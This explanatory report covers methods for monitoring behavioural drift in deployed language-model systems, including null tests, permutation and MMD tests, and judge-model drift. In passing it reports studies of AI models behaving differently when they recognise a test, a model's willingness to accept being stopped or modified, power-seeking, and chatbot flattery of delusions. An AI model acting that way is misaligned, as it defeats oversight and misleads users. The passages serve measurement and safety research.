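# Monitoring behavioural change in deployed language-model systems and deciding which changes are acceptable

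## What can change in a deployed system, and why "changed" does not mean "worse"

A deployed language-model system is the whole service that a person uses when typing a question into a chatbot, or that a company's software calls to have a document summarised. Its core is a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The system also includes fixed instructions, search tools, safety filters and the software that runs everything, all of which affect the output. The operator is whoever runs or depends on the system and is responsible for what it does. This is often not the company that trained the model. A bank with a customer-support assistant is an operator, and so is a research group that has built a study on somebody else's chatbot.

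Monitoring behavioural change means checking whether the system still responds as it did before. This is fairly easy with conventional software, because a programmer who relies on another team's library picks a numbered version, tests it, and chooses when to move to the next one. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) argues that hosted language models break this arrangement, because the provider can update the model, its safety policies and the serving infrastructure without changing the system's address.

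### The parts that can change

The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and people who suspect a change usually suspect them. But behaviour can move while the weights stand still. Take the sampling temperature. The model gives each candidate token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Changing only the temperature $T$ changes the distribution from which the system draws every answer. If two candidate tokens score 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being chosen at $T = 1$ and an 88% chance at $T = 0.5$.

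| Part | What can change | What an operator using a hosted model can see or pin |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training, or a different model altogether | Not visible. A dated version name is a promise from the provider; a "latest" name moves by design |
| System prompt (fixed instructions ahead of the conversation) | Wording, rules, persona | The operator's own text, fully; the provider's text in a chat product, usually not |
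| Sampling and reasoning settings | Temperature, length limits, how long the model reasons before answering | Mostly adjustable through a programming interface, much less so in a chat product |
| Retrieval | The documents the system looks up | An operator can freeze its own collection, but not the live web |
| Tools | Search engines, calculators, other companies' services | Own tools, yes; outside services change on their owners' schedule |
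| Memory | Notes carried over from earlier conversations | An operator can often switch it off or clear it for a test |
| Routing and filters | Which model takes a request, and which answers a filter blocks | Mostly hidden |
| Numerical precision | Rounding the weights to fewer digits (quantisation) to save money | Hidden, unless the operator runs the model itself |
| Hardware and serving software | Processors, low-level code, how requests share a batch | Hidden, and hard to hold fixed even on one's own machines |

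Providers typically offer endpoints pinned to a model version (an endpoint is the address to which a program sends its requests). But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that users have no practical way to verify that a pinned model stays the same. The paper also describes three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of Grok, the chatbot on the platform X. The company behind Grok blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

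Operators also make changes, and these don't always have the effect they wanted. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), additions meant to improve a prompt moved three measures in different directions: how well the output kept to a strict data format, cited its sources, and followed instructions.

### Behaviour as a distribution

Ask a language model the same question twice and it may give two different answers. A single answer therefore tells the operator little about whether anything has changed, and a usable definition has to cover the whole spread of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, supply one. Let $\pi$ be a fixed distribution over prompts, and let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the system returns the text $y$ when it receives the prompt $x$. That conditional distribution is the system's behaviour. Let $Q(y \mid x)$ be the same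 quantity for another system, or for the same system at a later date. Behaviour has not changed on $\pi$ if, for every prompt and every answer,

$$\pi(x)\,P(y \mid x) = \pi(x)\,Q(y \mid x)$$

and it has changed if the two sides differ anywhere. Nothing in this refers to quality. A system that has become more accurate has changed, and so has one that has merely become chattier. The definition is also relative to the prompts: a change that affects only Portuguese legal questions will not appear if $\pi$ contains none.

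An operator who cares only about the system's decisions can use a coarser measure. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) reduces each output to a decision $d(x)$, such as the option chosen in a multiple-choice question, and counts the inputs on which the decision differs between the old and new versions. This count can be made without knowing the correct answers, and a change that fixes a mistake counts the same as one that introduces a mistake.

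Sending the same prompts before and after separates a change in the system from a change in what people ask. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an assistant refuses 1% of billing questions and 21% of medical ones, and that a tenth of its traffic is medical. Its overall refusal rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 21% = 3%. If the medical share doubles the next month, the rate becomes 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%. An operator who saw only the overall rate would conclude that the system had become more cautious, though $P(y \mid x)$, the distribution of its responses to a given prompt, has not changed. A shift in traffic can also hide a real change. The measuring procedure has to stay fixed too. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that a new marking scheme or a new judge can change measured reliability without any change in the service.

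### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Most of the confusion over "changed" and "worse" goes back to a July 2023 paper, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI offered both versions of each model as separate snapshots, so the researchers could ask them identical questions. They added tasks in an October revision, and the table draws on both editions.

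| Task and measure | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
|---|---|---|
| "Is this number prime?", 500 primes: correct | 97.6% → 2.4% | 7.4% → 86.8% |
| The same with 500 composite numbers added: correct | 84.0% → 51.1% | 49.6% → 76.2% |
| Sensitive questions: answered directly | 21.0% → 5.0% | 2.0% → 8.0% |
| 50 easy programming problems: code passes exactly as returned | 52% → 10% | 22% → 2% |
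| The same after removing text that is not code | 52% → 70% | 46% → 48% |

The July version reported results only for prime numbers and unedited code, and the press took them as proof that GPT-4 had declined. Confino's (2023) report in *Fortune* put the fall from 98% to 2% in its headline. Many users already believed that GPT-4 had deteriorated, and now they had a figure to cite.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so "yes" was always the right answer. They ran the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes greater than 30. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it was composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. On their reading, all four versions were guessing rather than testing for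 primality, and the updates had changed the guess. In the coding test, the June version of GPT-4 had started to wrap its programs in formatting marks that display well in a chat window but make the file invalid as a program. Nobody had checked whether the code inside was correct. When Chen and colleagues later removed the marks, they found that GPT-4's pass rate had risen.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished capability from behaviour in general. A capability is something a model can do under some prompt, while behaviour is what it does under the prompt it receives. Pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, creates the capabilities. Fine-tuning, which is cheap and frequent, then brings them out or suppresses them. To show that a model has lost a capability, a tester would have to try other prompts and find that those fail too.

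This explanation mostly fits the October figures. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on an evenly split set, and June's 51.1% looks like that. March's 84.0% is harder to attribute to constant guessing. Some of the disagreement may arise because Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with small factors, to block shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. On another of the added tasks, counting "happy numbers" (a property that depends on repeatedly summing the squares of a number's digits), GPT-4 fell from 83.6% to 35.2% when told to reason step by step, but rose slightly, from 27.0% to 32.0%, without that instruction. The June version had largely stopped benefiting from a prompt that used to work, and this seems to be where the loss lay. The change in behaviour hurt performance, but it does not show that the ability had disappeared.

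The reply's assumption that the service uses the same pre-trained model throughout holds less well today. Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider may serve a quantised copy, or switch to a lighter model when traffic peaks. Capability can then drop while the model's name stays the same, so an operator should not assume that the same name means the same capability.

A change can break a product even if it doesn't make the model worse. Software that passed GPT-4's output straight to an interpreter broke in June because of the formatting marks around the code, even when the code itself was good. Willison (2023), a programmer who doubted that the model had got worse, still thought the missing release notes might be the biggest part of the story, because nobody can build dependable software on a platform that changes in undocumented ways.

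### The same name, two months apart

Chen and colleagues compared versions with different dates in their names, so an operator could tell that there were two. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, report a case with no such dates to alert operators. They studied how far chatbots encourage delusional or conspiratorial thinking. A second language model played a trusting, suggestible user and held 20-turn conversations with the chatbot, each starting from one of 14 opening messages. Graders marked each reply for four positive behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting professional help, and four negative ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

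An earlier benchmarking project, SpiralBench, ran the same openings on the gpt-5-chat-latest endpoint in mid-August 2025, just after the release of ChatGPT-5, and negative behaviour outweighed positive by roughly ten to one. In early October, the endpoint had the same name, but positive behaviour outweighed negative by about the same ratio.

Different teams ran the two tests, but a difference in set-up is unlikely to explain the reversal, because the older ChatGPT-4o, also tested at both dates, scored about the same each time. The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. A language model graded this comparison, whereas human graders, who marked only the October conversations, put the positive side ahead by 5.05 to 1.95, nearer two and a half to one. Long conversations also amplify small differences, because each reply shapes the simulated user's next message. OpenAI's documentation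 describes the name as a pointer to whichever snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so OpenAI broke no promise. One endpoint and 14 openings are too little evidence for Kirgis and colleagues' conclusion that safety benchmarking is "practically for naught" when the product can change the next day. The case does show that a test result needs a date when the model name can point to different snapshots over time.

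Results also depend on whether the tester uses the programming interface or the chat window. For ChatGPT-4o, the human graders found negative behaviour at 12.70 through the programming interface and 7.40 in the chat window, although OpenAI presents the two as near equivalents. An operator who monitors one while customers use the other is not monitoring the system those customers use.

In both episodes, whether the change made the system better or worse was not a reliable sign of how much it mattered. ChatGPT-5's reversal was an improvement by most standards, but it still invalidated the August result.

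### Three questions, in order

An operator who suspects a change needs to determine whether behaviour has changed, whether the change is acceptable, and what they may now claim about the system's reliability. Each answer builds on the one before but requires different evidence. Detecting a change requires two sets of outputs to compare, and judging it requires a standard. A reliability claim also requires a description of how people actually use the system and a definition of failure. Old evidence does not automatically carry over to that claim, and *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) advises recording what changed before reusing any earlier estimate.

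Much official guidance starts instead from the standard. In *Statement 38*, the Australian Government tells agencies to monitor drift "as per pre-defined metrics". *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) says a behavioural shift occurs only when a chosen metric moves by more than a chosen threshold, which is ten percentage points in its medical example. This definition suits the paper's purpose of explaining a shift in some particular behaviour, but using it to decide what to monitor would miss a good deal. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, well within a ten-point threshold, yet 12.2% of its answers had changed. These figures imply that between 4.2% and 8.2% of the questions went from right to wrong. Any improvement in other answers would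 not help a user who had come to rely on one of those.

Detection can also come first because the operator often has no standard yet for judging a change. It may not know what it wants until it sees a particular change, and its users may disagree. For example, some users see GPT-4's refusal to answer sensitive questions as a safeguard, while others find it a nuisance. Zhao argues that the same service can be reliable for one group and not for another, since they ask different things and count different things as failures. Waiting for all of them to agree would delay detection for a long time.

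A dated snapshot is available only until the provider retires it, and a name such as gpt-5-chat-latest can be moved to a new model at any time. Nobody can now send a new question to gpt-5-chat-latest as it stood in August 2025, and Kirgis and colleagues could make their comparison only because SpiralBench had kept its results. Saved answers, unlike saved scores, can also be marked again if evaluators later decide to measure something else. The 2023 code seemed much worse under one marking rule and better under another, and the second marking was possible because the text still existed. Evaluators can therefore decide later which changes they prefer, but they can record the baseline, meaning the behaviour that later behaviour is compared with, only while the old system is still available.

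Testing for change without saying which behaviour is better still involves choices. Somebody has to pick the prompts and decide whether to compare whole texts or only decisions. These choices determine which changes the test can detect, but not whether a change is welcome. A more practical worry is that the test will nearly always find a change. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on programming examples and, after a single pass through the training data, could often detect the effect in how it continued Wikipedia paragraphs. Knowing only that a system has changed is therefore not much help in making a decision. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running such systems safely, reasonably treats a nonzero rate of changed outcomes between versions as a reason to inspect the affected requests, not as a failure in itself.

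### What each level of access permits

How much an operator can learn depends on what the provider lets it see. An operator that sees only text can save answers, compare them with later ones and count changed decisions. This works on any service, even a closed one. But each answer is a single draw from the model's output distribution, so small changes take many draws to find. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer draws because it seeks out prompts on which more than one token ties for most likely.

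Some providers also return token probabilities, which are the model's estimates for its most likely next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues got responses from 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and 164 of them (23%) returned these probabilities, for between 5 and 20 tokens each. The probabilities vary even when nothing has changed, but they carry far more information than the single token the system prints, enough to reveal a single step of fine-tuning in the group's experiments. A shift in them does not show whether the provider altered the model or only moved it to other machines. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities of two versions, which can sometimes indicate what the fine-tuning was for, though the method struggles when a provider returns only the top five tokens and the two lists barely overlap.

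An operator that holds the weights can keep a copy and test the old model years later, even with new prompts. To restore the old system, it also has to preserve the prompts, documents and software around the model. It can also read the model's internal activity, which occasionally reveals something the answers do not. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, part of it subtly harmful. The internal readings moved steadily as the harmful share grew, but the answers looked no different from those of a model trained on sound advice until that share reached 90%. With the model's reasoning switched off, the answers changed along with the internal readings, so a tester with access only to text could have caught the drift by running the same questions in both modes.

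## Choosing what to record and measuring the noise of an unchanged system

An operator can collect evidence about behaviour by sending fixed probes, by sampling live traffic, or by shadowing a new version before its release.

Probes are inputs that the operator sends repeatedly, so that a change in what people ask cannot affect the comparison. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe such a monitor in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. In each round, it sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of general-purpose prompts and compares the answers with those from an earlier round. They tested it on models they hosted themselves, changing one thing at a time. The monitor detected a different model family, a newer version, different serving software and coarser rounding of the weights in the next round. It took 18 rounds to detect a reduction in temperature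 from 0.7 to 0.6.

Probes can't detect changes in how a model answers questions outside the set. They may also look like tests, which would make them unreliable for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Kaplan had two judge models rate how likely his probes were to come from a test, and the average rating was 6 out of 7. Answers to the most test-like questions drifted no more or less than answers to the others. This is some evidence that looking like a test doesn't distort measurements of accidental drift, but it is little evidence about a model that hides a change on purpose.

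Live traffic includes requests that testers would not think of. But each request usually arrives once and gets one answer, so the operator has to compare this month's requests with last month's, and a shift in the mix of requests can look like a change in the system. Sorting requests by topic helps to separate the two, and makes changes confined to one topic easier to find. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a mild drop in quality on a single topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, even when a strong judge model scored 30% of the items, while a monitor that tracked each topic separately could detect it with the same amount of scoring.

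Shadowing means running a candidate version on real requests beside the current one, without showing its answers to users. Both versions receive the same requests, so the operator can apply Usama and Qadir's count of changed decisions directly. The operator needs access to both versions at once, so shadowing works for a company planning its own update but not for one whose provider has already replaced the model without notice. Shadowing is also harder when a system takes actions as well as answering, because the two versions' actions can conflict, for example if both try to book the last seat on a flight.

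Operators of hosted models will therefore depend mostly on probes. Kaplan suggests drawing these probes unpredictably from live traffic, which would make them harder to recognise, though he did not test this.

### What to keep from each answer

The full text of each response is the most useful thing to save, but comparing responses word for word is usually too strict because it counts harmless rewording as a change. Token probabilities, where the provider returns them, also show how close the model came to choosing a different token.

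An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) uses embeddings to find copied system prompts. For each of 25 queries, it averages the embeddings of three answers, then compares the averages, which was enough in its experiments. But an average discards the spread, so it will not change if an update makes the answers more varied around the same centre. Leshin and colleagues keep every embedding and compare the whole sets, so a change in spread also affects the result. Any embedding also misses some differences. For example, two prescriptions that differ by one digit in the dose may get nearly identical lists.

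A judge model grades each answer against written criteria. Its scores are easy to read, but they cover only what the criteria mention. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that writes up a doctor's visit and leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the criteria have no item on follow-up instructions, the note can pass. Adding the item may not be enough. The paper cites a study of eight judge designs in which the judges did little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed.

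For systems that use tools, the final answer is only part of the behaviour. Abou Mrad and colleagues note that a correct answer can follow an unsafe path, so a reviewer may also need the sequence of tool calls. For example, a customer might receive the same message from a support agent that now issues a refund before checking the order, when it used to check first.

Some useful records, such as the reason each reply ended, need no interpretation. After Kaplan fine-tuned a reasoning model on sound medical advice, the model used up its 8,000-token limit without answering at least once on 30% of the probes. The unmodified model almost never did. A log of why each reply ended would have shown that something had changed, but not what the change was.

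### Neutral only about direction

The operator compares some summary $\phi(y)$ of each answer $y$, whatever form the record takes. If $\phi$ gives two answers the same value, a shift from one to the other cannot appear in the results. The choice of probes also affects the results, because a set with ten medical questions and one legal question gives medicine ten times the weight of law in any total.

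The amount of noise measured depends on how the answers are compared. Usama and Qadir ran an unchanged model twice on 2,000 chat prompts, altering only how the requests were grouped for processing. The text differed in 83% of the answers, but another language model judged that the substance differed in 21%. Neither figure is the true amount of difference, because someone has to decide whether wording counts, and the answer may differ between a tutoring service and a program that reads the output automatically.

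Detecting change without preferring one outcome is neutral only about the direction of the change. A move from refusing to answering counts as much as the reverse, but somebody has already decided that refusals are worth counting. An operator can still start recording before defining good behaviour, because people who disagree about whether a chatbot should refuse more questions can agree that they want to know when its refusals change.

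A broad probe set makes the result depend less on what the operator expected to change. In Kaplan's initial trial run, which covered seven kinds of behaviour, harmful fine-tuning lowered the overall score by only 2.6 points (interval −8.2 to +2.4), but one measure, of whether the model declines resources and powers its task does not need, fell by about 18 points. Usama and Qadir trained a model on false facts. Only 5.3% of decisions outside those facts changed overall, but about 90% changed on questions about neighbouring facts. Breadth therefore helps only if the operator looks at each group of probes separately. Each result then rests on fewer probes, and every extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm.

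### The null test

Before interpreting a difference between two versions, the operator needs to know how much the system's behaviour varies when the system has not changed. The null test takes two samples from the same unchanged system and compares them exactly as the operator would compare an old version with a new one, so any difference it finds is noise.

An unchanged system can give different answers to the same prompt, most obviously because of random sampling. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness by making the model always take its highest-scoring token (greedy decoding), but answers can still vary. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes this to rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. In BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, adding 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 256, because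 the format cannot represent 257 and rounds it to 256. Adding the two ones first gives 258. Servers process requests in batches, and the order of addition depends on the batch, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. These differences are tiny and change a token only when two tokens nearly tie, but the model then generates the rest of its answer from different text.

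Hardware and number formats also affect the output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares greedy decoding across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Accuracy was almost perfectly reproducible in a 32-bit format but unstable in BF16. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found that switching between two 16-bit formats changed the output even on identical hardware. Engineers can force the same order of addition for every batch, but this is slow. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a 63% drop in speed for one central operation, and suggests that the slowdown may be why such methods are still used mainly for debugging and verification.

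A null test measures only noise from conditions that differ between its two samples. If both samples come from the same machine within a minute, the test misses differences between machines, and Kaplan's unmodified model varied by up to about 3 percentage points from one server instance to another. Leshin and colleagues monitored Kimi K2 at several providers in November 2025. Nearly every round at DeepInfra registered as a change, while none did at Moonshot, the model's developer. An operator using DeepInfra would need to spread null samples over hours or days, but a longer period increases the risk that a real change occurs within it and gets counted as noise.

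### The self-disagreement floor

Usama and Qadir measured how often an unchanged model makes a different decision when only the batching changes. They call this the self-disagreement floor:

$$\lambda_0 = P\big(d(x) \neq d'(x)\big)$$

Here $d(x)$ and $d'(x)$ are the same model's decisions on input $x$ in two runs. The table gives results for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

| Output | What counts as a change | Changed by re-batching alone |
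|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, letter chosen | A different letter | 0.71% (Qwen), 0.95% (Llama) |
| The same kind of question, answer written out | A different answer | 0.2% (Qwen), 0.5% (Llama) |
| Maths problems solved step by step | A different final number | 4.0–6.8% |
| Short factual answers | Different substance | 4.6–5.2% |
| Open-ended chat | Different substance | 21.4% (Qwen), 11.4% (Llama) |
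| Open-ended chat | Any difference in the text | 82.8% (Qwen), 32.0% (Llama) |

The chat answers were generated without random sampling, so the noise floor would probably be higher at an ordinary temperature. An update that altered the substance of 5% of chat answers would be indistinguishable from this noise. Larger changes are still detectable, since ordinary fine-tuning on medical, legal or policy examples changed the substance of 40–51% of answers. The chat figures depend on a judge model whose error rate Usama and Qadir did not check against human readers.

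An operator with access to token probabilities can lower the noise floor by excluding near-ties, where the top two options have almost the same score. Suppose noise moves each option's score by at most $\delta$. The leading option can lose $\delta$ and the runner-up can gain $\delta$, so the decision can flip only if the gap between them was $2\delta$ or less. When Usama and Qadir kept only decisions with a clear gap, self-disagreement fell to 0.04% for Qwen and 0.01% for Llama. The remaining decisions still covered 96.5% and 92.4% of their traffic, respectively. Excluding near-ties also makes the measurement somewhat less sensitive, because mild updates tend to flip near-ties first.

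Asking more questions makes an average more precise but does not lower this floor. If a system answers "yes" to every question with probability 0.9, independently each time, two runs will disagree on an average of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the questions, however many there are. The difference between the two runs' shares of "yes" averages zero, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.18/n}$ for $n$ questions. That is 4.2 percentage points for 100 questions and 0.42 for 10,000. Averages over many questions can therefore reveal shifts far below the floor, but they miss changes in opposite directions that cancel out.

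### Kaplan's calibrated instrument

Kaplan works with averages of this kind and treats the procedure like a laboratory scale. It should read zero when the system hasn't changed, respond to changes of known size, and have a stated precision.

Kaplan's main experiments use 30 questions on self-interest, which test whether the model declines resources and powers its task does not need, and 30 on oversight, which test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question comes in six paraphrases. There are also 35 plainly harmful requests, without paraphrases. A separate language model, the classifier, sorts the replies into categories, and the score is the percentage in the category Kaplan counts as aligned. This score treats a higher percentage as better, and it misses some changes. For example, hedging and openly seeking more power both count as not aligned, so a shift from one to the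 other doesn't change the score. An operator who wants a neutral record could compare the shares of all the categories.

Six paraphrases do not give six independent pieces of evidence, because a model that answers one version badly will probably answer the others badly too. If the answers to $m$ paraphrases have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is larger than for independent answers by a factor of

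$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If replies to the same question were perfectly correlated, 180 replies to 30 questions would give only as much information as 30 replies. In Kaplan's data, the correlation multiplied the variance by up to three, so treating every reply as independent could have made the margins of error too narrow by a factor of about 1.7. He therefore uses the question as the statistical unit and calculates intervals by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases.

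For the null test, each of 40 model configurations answered every question twice. The signed difference in self-interest between the two samples averaged 0.6 points, and the typical size of the difference was about 3 points. The 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 configurations, as expected by chance. Most of the noise came from the models, since the classifier gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored the same replies and accounted for only 2–16% of the variability in the self-interest comparisons. More questions would therefore improve precision much more than a better classifier.

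The smallest detectable shift is the one that a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time, which equals 2.8 standard errors. With 30 questions, it was about 3 points on self-interest for Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on, where nearly all replies were aligned and varied little. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, it was as high as 10.8 points. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, detecting a 5-point shift for Llama would take 30 × (10.8/5)² ≈ 140 questions. On the harmful requests, the smallest detectable shift was 11 to 23 points.

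Kaplan made known changes to models by fine-tuning them on sets of 6,000 medical questions in which some of the answers were harmful. He compared each result with a model fine-tuned only on correct answers, because that also changes behaviour. With reasoning off, it cut Qwen's refusals of harmful requests by 31 points. The table shows the change in aligned self-interest replies, in percentage points.

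| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

At a 75% harmful share, the same weights look unchanged with reasoning on and 30 points worse with it off. Even a little reasoning can hide most of the drift. In a separate run, 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off mid-thought, reduced the measured drift from 20.9 points to 4.7. Only 6 of 349 replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer, so the model does not seem to have been reasoning its way to bad positions and then concealing them. Kaplan thinks it more likely that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed the model's direct answers, or that reasoning can restore the behaviour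 it learned in earlier safety training.

Kaplan tested two small open models that he had altered deliberately, not any provider's update. It is unknown whether reasoning hides as much in larger models, but the reasoning setting still belongs in the record.

### When the judge changes

Kaplan argues that a judge need not be more capable than the model it grades, because its biases cancel when it scores the versions before and after a change. The biases cancel only if the judge stays the same, and a hosted judge can change as easily as the system it is grading.

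Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Severity shifted in all five comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same provider, with average marks changing by +45, −133, −19, +125 and −71 points. A school that upgraded its judge from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen average marks for the same essays fall by 133 points. The usual check, correlation with human marks, would have given little warning, because it was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 models. The audit compared openly named versions, so it does not measure how often providers make unannounced changes.

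The remedy is to keep a fixed set of reference cases and have the current judge rescore them at intervals. The monitored system does not affect these cases, so, as Li points out, only a change in the judge can shift their scores systematically. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts with a probability of at least 86%, but the 19-point shift needed about 100. If people have marked the reference essays, the operator can also correct for the shift. Correcting with 100 marked essays reduced the false 133-point fall to almost zero on average, although a single correction could still be off by about 13 points. The operator should save the old judge's scores in advance, because that judge may become unavailable. One of Sunkavalli's judges did so during the study and refused all 12 of the essays he used to check for changes.

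A new version of a judge model can change the spread and ranking of its scores in ways that an average does not show. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of them the same score, while still writing a specific justification for each. Compared with its predecessor's top 30% of proposals, 59% of the selection changed. Recalibration can correct a uniform shift towards harsher or more lenient scores, but it cannot restore the earlier ranking or distinctions that the judge no longer makes. Zhang and Yang propose scoring about 200 reference cases and checking the spread and ranking as well as the average.

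Upgrading the judge model doesn't reliably help either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found no robust gain between adjacent releases of the MiniMax models they used as judges. The judge's instructions need to be kept fixed too. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of medical note-writing software in which changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

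Reference cases may not resemble current work. In Zhang and Yang's study, a newer Gemma model was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the reference proposals but by only 0.11 on the wider pool, a difference that could have been due to chance. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore advise pairing fixed cases with expert review of fresh ones. The review should include a random sample of the outputs that the judge passed, to catch errors it failed to recognise.

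## Testing whether behaviour differs between two dates

An operator with saved answers from two dates can test whether they differ by more than noise would explain. The test starts from the null hypothesis that nothing has changed, so $P = Q$ for every prompt in the set. It then measures how surprising the saved answers would be if that were true.

### Permutation tests

If the system hasn't changed, the labels "March" and "April" on its answers are interchangeable. A permutation test therefore measures the difference between the two dates, then shuffles the labels many times and measures the difference again after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

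Suppose an operator sends the same prompt four times each month and records the log-probability (the natural logarithm of the probability) that the model gives to "Yes" as the first token.

| | Four readings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| March | −1.02, −1.00, −0.99, −1.01 | −1.005 |
| April | −1.06, −1.07, −1.05, −1.08 | −1.065 |

The average log-probability of "Yes" fell by 0.060 between the two months, which is a drop from 36.6% to 34.5% in ordinary probabilities. There are 70 ways to split the eight numbers into two groups of four. Exchanging −1.02 and −1.05, for instance, gives a difference of 0.045. Only the real split and the same split with the months swapped give a difference as large as 0.060, so p = 2/70 = 0.029. The operator therefore rejects the null hypothesis of no change at the usual 5% level.

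The practical minimum for this test is four readings per date. With three per date, there are only 20 ways to split the readings between the dates, so p cannot fall below 0.1. With 24 per date, there are about 32 trillion, so software tries a random sample of perhaps a thousand.

The test is valid only if the date labels are interchangeable when nothing has changed. Answers to different prompts are not interchangeable, so the operator has to shuffle labels only within each prompt. The operator also has to spread the requests over hours and servers, as in a null test, because otherwise a move between machines may produce the same p-value of 0.029.

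### Tests that need only text

Log-probabilities are easy to subtract, but most operators have only text. Gao and colleagues compare two sets of texts with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and call the resulting procedure model equality testing. It needs a kernel, a function $k(y, y')$ that scores how alike two texts are. If nothing has changed, a March answer should resemble an April answer about as much as it resembles another March answer. MMD measures the shortfall:

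$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_P')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q, y_Q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_Q)]$$

The first term is the average similarity of two answers from the first date, the second is the same for the second date, and the third compares answers across dates. Gao and colleagues mostly use a kernel that counts the positions where two answers have the same token, which is related to the Hamming distance. Say the March answers are "The cat sat" and "The cat slept", and the April answers are "A cat sat" and "A cat slept". The two answers from each month match at two positions. The four pairs across the months match at 2, 1, 1 and 2 positions, an average of 1.5. The estimate is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1, and shuffling the date labels shows whether 1 is unusually large.

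The kernel determines which changes the test can find. If it records only whether a program passes its tests, MMD becomes a comparison of accuracy. If it scores 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others, the test can in principle detect any difference, but it needs very large samples because long answers rarely repeat word for word. The Hamming kernel needs far fewer samples but misses some changes, because it compares how often each token appears at each position and ignores which tokens occur together. For example, if a system used to answer "Yes, safe" half the time and "No, unsafe" the other half, and now splits its answers evenly between "Yes, unsafe" and "No, safe", the Hamming MMD is zero.

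In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, with an average of ten answers per snippet. Their test's median power, the probability of detecting a real change, was 77.4% across several kinds of quantisation and a watermark. The test was much weaker at detecting a move from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. In the summer of 2024, they compared 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models with Meta's published weights, and 11 differed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. An operator without published weights can use the endpoint's own earlier answers as the reference.

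Counting matches by position makes the MMD test sensitive to formatting. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that MMD rejected one provider's copy of a Mistral model in every trial. The provider's software left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one. With the space restored, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

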